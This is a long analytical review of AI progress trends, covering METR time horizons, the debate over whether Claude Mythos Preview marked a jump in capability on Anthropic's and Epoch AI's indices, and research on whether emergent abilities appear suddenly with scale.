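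METR treats the growth in time horizons as exponential. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison includes few of the models used to estimate the faster recent growth rates, so it is weak evidence about whether growth has since accelerated.

With faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 200, 180, 162 days and so on. Infinitely many of them would take 2,000 days in total, so the time horizon would become infinite by then. An exponential that switched to a faster rate in 2024 would look much the same today but would always stay finite. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves favoured separate time-horizon trends for reasoning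 models and other models, though some smooth curves did nearly as well.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring progress in human task time. On METR's trend line, every doubling of that time counts as an equal step, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the steps are not equally hard for models. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated how difficulty for AI varies with task length. Difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

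The time horizon rose fastest from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, going from 5 minutes to 60 in about nine months, a doubling every 80 days. Much of that rise was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced it.

It can't explain all of the speed-up since 2024, however. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 in 346 days, doubling every 97 days. All of that growth was above 30 minutes, and it was still about twice as fast as the average since 2019, a doubling every 196 days. With Claude Opus 4.6's lower value from the private tasks, the doubling time is 122 days, still well below 196. This comparison is better evidence of a lasting speed-up than the 89-day fit, although it depends heavily on the newest and least certain horizon.

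An S-shaped curve would grow almost exponentially at first and then level off at some maximum. METR rejects this curve because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. It also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to wildly different maximums. The formula for the simplest S-curve shows how little difference there is:

H = E ÷ (1 + E/L)

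Here E is the horizon on the exponential, L is the maximum and H is the horizon on the S-curve. When the exponential reaches 12 hours, an S-curve with a maximum of 100 hours is at 10.7 hours, and one with a maximum of 40 hours is at 9.2 hours. Both are well inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. When the exponential reaches 100 hours, the S-curves would be at 50 and 29 hours, and the differences would be easy to see with suitable tasks.

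METR's suite can't measure horizons that long, so it can't yet settle the question. An S-shaped curve is possible, but no evidence currently supports it. A suite with too few long tasks could even make progress appear to level off when it hasn't, as faulty items did on SWE-bench Verified.

### Other kinds of work

If the steady growth reflects a general improvement in AI, it should also appear outside METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though the data were often less reliable. METR found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

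The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, estimates a similar time horizon for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that this horizon doubles every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two newer models then exceeded the faster trend. The institute was sensibly cautious about calling this a new trend, because two models are too few to distinguish a jump from a change in the growth rate.

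Models may be improving more slowly at work inside companies than any of these tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's horizons imply. It says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than one would predict by extending METR's trend.

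The lower level is unsurprising because real work is messier than a self-contained test. METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The slower growth is a more serious challenge to the trend, though four months is a short period, and employees may give a model harder work as it improves, which would hide part of the gain.

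In November 2026, METR tried to measure more of this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

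In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are difficult to use in reinforcement learning because the work is hard to check automatically. These results show a gap in ability in late 2026, but METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models to find out whether judgment is improving more slowly.

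## One release examined as a possible jump: Claude Mythos Preview

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is too imprecise to show whether the model was a jump, but other measures are better for testing this. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The company reported "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. Anthropic also published a test of its own trend for the first time, and other analysts soon drew quite different conclusions from mostly the same scores.

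### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI), an internal version of Epoch AI's index. AECI uses the same S-shaped formula and covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few benchmarks connect the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI directly with ECI.

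To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes only those of its own models that beat all its earlier ones. It fits one line to their scores up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint ÷ slope before it

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means AECI is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic is interested in this because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. AI can't have sped up progress if progress as a whole has not sped up, but if it has, Anthropic still has to find out why.

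Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

### Two months and one model

The slope before the breakpoint is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the slope after it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, and no other model advanced the company's frontier in between. The later slope is therefore essentially the gain between those two models divided by two months. An error of one point in Mythos Preview's score would change that slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by almost 0.4. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the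 slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio about 2.9.

A large ratio also doesn't require faster progress. Suppose a trend keeps rising at b points a year but includes a one-off gain of J points. If an analyst puts the breakpoint just before the gain and measures the slope after t years, then

slope ratio = 1 + J ÷ (b × t)

With a jump of 5.8 points and a steady rate of 13.6 points a year, which are Anthropic's later figures for Mythos Preview and the line before it, the ratio falls as time passes:

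| Time since the breakpoint | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months (from Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 4.4 months (from Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |

The values for two and 4.4 months are not far from Anthropic's ratios of 4.28 and 1.86, so a single jump with no lasting acceleration could have produced both. Only later models could show whether it did.

The score itself was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were left to place it precisely. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how the ratio changed. It also refitted the index with only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. It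 considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

### The distance from the earlier line

A simpler measure is how far a new model lies above the trend line through its predecessors. Anthropic reported this figure nine days later in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The line through eight earlier Anthropic models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

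This measure doesn't involve dividing by two months, so it is much more stable than the slope ratio. Five months is also far too small to count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition.

Opus 4.7 is a useful comparison because it came from Anthropic in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic scored both on the same index. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks had become too generous, or if all of its research had suddenly sped up, Opus 4.7 should also have been well above the line. But it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. The cause was therefore probably specific to Mythos Preview.

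### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributes the gain to specific advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that the less capable AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

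Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But testing promising ideas at scale also takes computing power, so Anthropic estimates that this gain speeds up overall progress less than twofold. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence, and they have little bearing on the jump itself, because only earlier models could have helped much to build Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that any effect of the new model on research would show up in its successors.

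Anthropic checked several claims from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model". It reached this conclusion mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers in everyday use. Outsiders can't check the interviews, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer, so its explanation needs support from other evidence.

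### Catching up with other companies

Anthropic's trend line contains only Anthropic's models. A company that has been behind its rivals can rise above its own trend by catching up, without advancing the frontier. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that this happened here. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, that Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, with no acceleration across the industry.

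Epoch AI's own scores support the first half of this. The table shows how far each Claude model was from the line for reasoning models from all companies.

| Release | Model | ECI | Distance from the all-company line |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | −1.9 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | −4.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | −5.2 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | −4.3 |
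| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | −2.1 |

Some of these gaps arise because the line runs only through record-setting reasoning models, and no Claude model set such a record before Claude Fable 5. Still, an Anthropic model could be about four points above its company's trend and only reach the all-company line.

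Mythos Preview is missing from the table because Epoch AI's public index has no score for it. Todd noted the same gap in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring, when people had to rely on outside estimates. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, gives three such estimates. Based on the benchmarks Anthropic had reported that Epoch AI also uses, the model's ECI is about 160.4, one month ahead of the all-company trend. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests gives 161.5, or two months ahead. A direct conversion from AECI gives 161, or 1.6 months ahead. Two of the three uncertainty ranges include zero, and none extends beyond four and a half months.

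On many individual tests, the lead was even smaller or absent. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This was ten points above the previous best but only about 1.2 months ahead of the trend. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Mythos Preview scored 82%, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, scored 82.7%.

The largest lead, ten months, was on SWE-bench Verified. To reach its score of 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the tasks that OpenAI had found faulty. Anthropic argues that the model did not improve mainly by memorizing solutions, but a ten-month lead on this test is poor evidence of better programming. The lead on SWE-bench Pro was about three months, and OpenAI later found many faulty tasks in that benchmark too.

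Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's conversion is meaningful. Caution is warranted because so few tests connect the two indices. But the estimates from *How good is Mythos?* that rely on public benchmark scores don't need this conversion, and they also put the model close to the all-company trend.

Mowshowitz accepts the comparison with other companies' models but thinks the right one is with other Claude models. In his view, Claude models have weaknesses that make them score lower on ECI than their rivals, and Mythos Preview should share those weaknesses. If it scores as well as the best models anyway, forecasts about Anthropic should account for that change. His point is sensible, but it doesn't contradict Naam's claim about the industry.

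### A larger model

Mythos Preview is also larger than Anthropic's Opus models. At a given time, a larger model usually does better than a smaller one, so the first model of a new size can lie above the trend line for smaller ones even if nothing else has changed. Mowshowitz explains the result this way. He doesn't consider the model a break in the trend once its size is taken into account, but he does consider Anthropic's new ability to make good use of that size a break. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he cites the fact that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old line as further support for his explanation.

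The gap between the two model sizes was about the same in April and June. In April, Mythos Preview was 4.8 AECI points further above Anthropic's line than Opus 4.7. In June, Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, scored 4.7 ECI points more than Opus 4.8, which was released 12 days earlier. The scales differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it is consistent with a fixed advantage from size.

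By late July, Claude Opus 5 had almost closed the gap, scoring 161.6, within a point of Fable 5, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still describes it as not more capable overall than Fable 5. Size alone can't explain how quickly Opus caught up, unless Opus 5 is much larger than Opus 4.8. Anthropic might have used its larger models to help train Opus 5, which is a common technique, or found improvements that suited the smaller size.

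The explanation from size is compatible with Anthropic's own, because a research advance may have allowed Anthropic to train such a large model successfully. Either way, the gain would be a one-off, and repeating it would take another advance or another increase in size.

A larger model also costs more to run. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, only about three points above Opus 4.6's 83.7%. Mythos Preview used about a fifth as many tokens, but each cost five times as much, so the total cost was about the same.

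### Cybersecurity scores

Mythos Preview may have been a jump in cybersecurity even if its general ability was close to the all-company trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses the ECI method to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

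*How good is Mythos?* had found almost the opposite a month earlier. Its median estimate, pooled over the cybersecurity results then available, put Mythos Preview ahead by 0.75 months and GPT-5.5 by 1.4 months. On CyberGym, one of the main tests, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger version in April. Many of the tests were also too close to saturation to separate the two models. Much of the seven-month lead came from new, harder benchmarks that could separate them, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

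The later estimate is more convincing because it uses the stronger version and tests on which scores could still rise, but it also has weaknesses. Epoch AI had to collect scores from several companies, sometimes by reading them off charts, and the benchmarks differ in how many attempts they allow. For ExploitGym, it treats 65% as the highest possible score because some of the tasks probably can't be solved, though it reports that any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results. Also, at the lower end of the interval, three months, Mythos Preview would match the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

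How evaluators report a score can also make progress look like a jump. The UK AI Security Institute's test The Last Ones has 32 steps, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its best attempt reached step 28. The share of completed runs went from 0 to 30%, while the best attempt improved by only four steps. Mowshowitz quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that any continuous progress can look sudden when measured by the share of tasks above some threshold. Mowshowitz replies that the tasks above the threshold are sometimes the ones that matter in practice.

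### Claude Fable 5 and the later models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a successor as Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, for the general public. If Mythos Preview had been the start of faster progress, its successor should have been even further above the old trend line. After a one-off jump, the successor should have been about as far above the line as Mythos Preview was.

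Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3, and 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview on the refitted index. Three rates from the earlier analysis give different predictions for the 63 days between the two models:

| Rate after Mythos Preview | Expected gain | Expected AECI |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (the old line) | 2.3 | 161.3 |
| 28.8 points a year (late slope from Opus 4.5) | 5.0 | 163.9 |
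| 67.4 points a year (late slope from Opus 4.6) | 11.6 | 170.5 |

The actual gain was 2.4 points, almost exactly what the old rate predicts. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the fastest rate is very unlikely. But a rate of 28.8 points a year remains possible, so one successor can't rule out a moderate acceleration.

Anthropic interprets the result as the old trend "simply shifted up" by the jump, with its slope unchanged and no sign that gains compound from model to model. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both stayed on the old trend line, and Anthropic (2026) had already judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance its frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

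METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. METR described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. The results are weak evidence that the advance was on trend, because the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic.

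On the public index, Fable 5 scored 162.5 when the all-company line was at 161.9. Epoch AI included Fable 5 when it fitted the line, so the comparison is not quite fair. Refitting the line to the other 12 models lowers it to about 161.8 on that date. Fable 5 is then 0.7 points above the line, which would reach the same score less than three weeks later. Fable 5's safeguards route some requests to Opus 4.8, which could lower its score slightly, but the general index has almost no tests in the fields where this happens most.

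Fable 5 also removes a problem with the dates. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the other models on the trend line are dated from when customers could use them, whereas Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement. This makes it look early, as the o3 preview did in December 2024. Fable 5 was generally available on its release date, and by then a model of this class was almost exactly on the all-company trend.

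Whether Mythos Preview was a jump therefore depends on the company, the field and the scale. For Anthropic's models on AECI, there is good evidence of a jump of about five months. For the whole industry on ECI, the lead was probably one or two months and may have been zero. In cybersecurity it was larger, about seven months on Epoch AI's index. The number of months also depends on the rate used for comparison, since 5.8 points take five months at Anthropic's recent rate but would have taken nearly a year at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year. A forecast of Anthropic's next large model should start from the raised trend line, but there is little reason to move the existing line when forecasting the best model from any company.

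## Training experiments: skills that appear suddenly with scale

Claude Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, but Anthropic also credited research advances, and outsiders can't separate their effects. Researchers can separate such causes by training sets of models that differ only in the amount of training or in size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones, but they are the most direct evidence on whether a skill can appear suddenly when only scale changes.

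### Emergent abilities

By 2022, researchers knew from scaling laws that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed out that some skills did not follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their examples came from published tests of several model families. The table shows the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

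| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
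| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context test show how a model's failure can mislead forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without a major design change. The improvement came between PaLM's 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions, but it could have been gradual, since there was no version in between.

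Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data can produce it in a smaller model. This happened on MMLU, where Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 with less computation, though it has 13 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Its makers gave each task a score for linearity, which is high if results improve steadily with size, and one for breakthroughness, which is high if most of the improvement comes at once. The formula for breakthroughness is

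(highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

with a minus sign if the best result came from a smaller model than the worst. Six models that score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% have a breakthroughness of 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 50%, it is 50. However, the measure is very sensitive to small changes in the flat part. Halving the changes among the first five models would double the breakthroughness to 100, although the final rise would be almost the same.

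### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and each is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰.

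| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The last 4 points of accuracy per step add 46 points to the score for whole answers, while the first 10 points add only 11. A researcher who tested only the first and last of these models would see the whole-answer score jump from almost nothing.

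Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. In their example, the loss on each token (a word or part of a word) is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting L tokens right in a row is then

exp(−L(N/c)^α)

If the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in model size, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the share of correct 20-token answers rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14% and 37%. The smaller models seem to lack the skill, although the loss falls at a constant rate.

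To test the argument, the researchers gave arithmetic problems to four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they counted only completely correct answers, accuracy on problems with longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them right, and the scores improved smoothly.

They also wrote more test questions. A model that gets 0.2% of answers right will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. With the larger tests, every size of GPT-3 did better than chance even when only completely correct answers counted.

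"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two rules. In a more direct check, the sudden gains of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the right answer. Chance may explain some of the other examples, since 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear.

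### Jumps made on purpose in vision models

If the choice of scoring method can create a jump, researchers should be able to use it to produce one in any kind of model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with vision models, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities.

Researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In two other experiments, networks learned to recognize handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly, but when the networks had to get several images in a row right to earn any credit, the curve again looked like those in the papers on emergence.

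These experiments show that harsh scoring is enough to produce an apparent jump, but not that it produced all such jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already considered harsh scoring as an explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models even while the usual scores stayed near chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete because it didn't show why the usual scores rose when they did or at what size a new ability would appear.

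The smoother score is also not always more useful. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof that is 95% correct may be useless. For such work, the rise from 1 to 82% in the table above is a real change in what the model can be used for, even if its cause is gradual.

The same arithmetic suggests why time horizons might grow exponentially without any jump in the underlying skill. If every step must be right, a model with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. With 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.5%, about 138. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of the task. This is only a rough picture, because real models can notice and correct their mistakes.

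### Thresholds in training loss

Some improvements are still sudden when the scoring is less strict. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks and plotted the results against training loss instead of model size.

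Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they had seen. On eight of the 12 sets, results improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a test of maths word problems, all models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. In formal terms, the score above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

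where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. Because loss falls smoothly with size, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size for models trained on the same amount of text.

Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with continuous scores, and the threshold remained. They also found a problem with the Brier score, which did improve before the threshold. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). A model that puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. The second model can therefore improve its score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA but not from GPT-3's arithmetic, which was measured with a different score.

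In the terms used for trends over time, these thresholds are changes of slope, not jumps, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. A forecaster who had only seen results at losses above 2.2 would still have missed the improvement, since the flat scores gave no sign of when it would begin.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds in a very different task, recalling and continuing sequences from earlier in the input. Larger models acquired the skills after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired them at nearly the same loss, except for the smallest model on one of the skills.

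The value of 2.2 isn't a general guide, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also say that further thresholds at larger scales aren't guaranteed.

A mathematical argument supports the idea that some skills need a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve without a certain number of layers, however its answers are scored. But experiments with repeated training runs have found that the minimum size for a skill may be far below the size at which most models succeed.

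### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, but the result depends partly on chance. A number called a seed determines the model's random starting values and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

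At many model sizes, the training runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that largely had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, even across that jump.

Suppose training runs score 90% if they acquire a skill and 10% if they don't. If the chance of acquiring it rises over five model sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average score rises evenly from 18% to 34%, 50%, 66% and 82%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 10% or 90%. Depending on the random seeds, the skill may seem to appear at the second size or the fifth, or to appear and then disappear.

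The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring doesn't explain them. There was also a real threshold in depth, since no single-layer model learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which the breakthrough became visible was not the minimum needed for the skill.

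The researchers found the same pattern in a real language model. They took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further from 80 seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all runs scored roughly as well as guessing or better. A version with three times as many parameters did so consistently at 10%. A small change in training data can thus produce the same kind of jump as a larger model.

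Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at when skills appear during training. They used Pythia, a set of open models with saved copies from throughout training, and compared ten models with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all 20 models of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

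Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The copies were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. It coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use for the next prediction. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns from just after the change into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the model had done poorly because it hadn't yet learned which earlier words to use.

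The researchers found the same cause in an artificial task where each answer depended on three of 16 digits. Models learned the task in a series of sudden steps, but when the researchers steered attention towards the right digits, the models learned it smoothly and almost immediately. Because both studies used very small models or simple skills, they can't show how often chance determines whether a leading model acquires an important ability.

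### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Sudden learning also occurs outside training on text. The best-known example is grokking, where a network memorizes its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns the general rule. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the original experiments, in which small networks learned modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. There is still no single accepted explanation, and a review in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several. The review also includes evidence that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt can appear during training and later fade.

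*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, which is used to train reasoning models. Language models were trained to write programs for symbolic puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. The share of complete successes stayed low for a long time, then rose abruptly and levelled off. This happened with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on both kinds of problem and with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on puzzles. In one case, performance collapsed as training continued.

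The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures, not only sharpen skills a model already has. The evidence is suggestive, but the curves show success on the training problems, so they are weak evidence about performance on new ones. Success is also scored as all-or-nothing, which could make gradual progress look abrupt.

In reinforcement learning, however, an all-or-nothing score can affect the learning itself. If a developer rewards only complete successes, a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance. The first few successes make further ones more likely, so learning can speed up sharply once they begin. A developer can shorten the initial period of little progress by rewarding partial success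 or starting with easier problems.

### Many small jumps and a smooth average

Sudden skills may seem hard to reconcile with the smooth fall in loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can occur at once. They assume that much of what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. The share of predictions that need the kth quantum is proportional to

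k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned n quanta, the part of its loss that it could still remove is roughly proportional to n^−α. This is a power law, the same smooth curve as in the scaling laws.

If α = 1, how often a skill is needed is inversely proportional to the square of its rank. The most common skill is needed in 61% of cases, the second in 15% and the third in 7%. In this example, each model has learned twice as many skills as the last.

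| Skills learned | Cases that need a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 3.7% |
| 32 | 1.9% |

Every skill in this example appears all at once, yet the share of failures soon falls by about half each time the number of skills doubles. The model with 16 skills lacks the twentieth skill entirely and the model with 32 has it in full, so the score on a test of that skill alone would go from zero to full marks. But only 0.15% of cases need the skill, so its sudden appearance doesn't show in the average, much as a jump in one skill can be hidden in the ECI.

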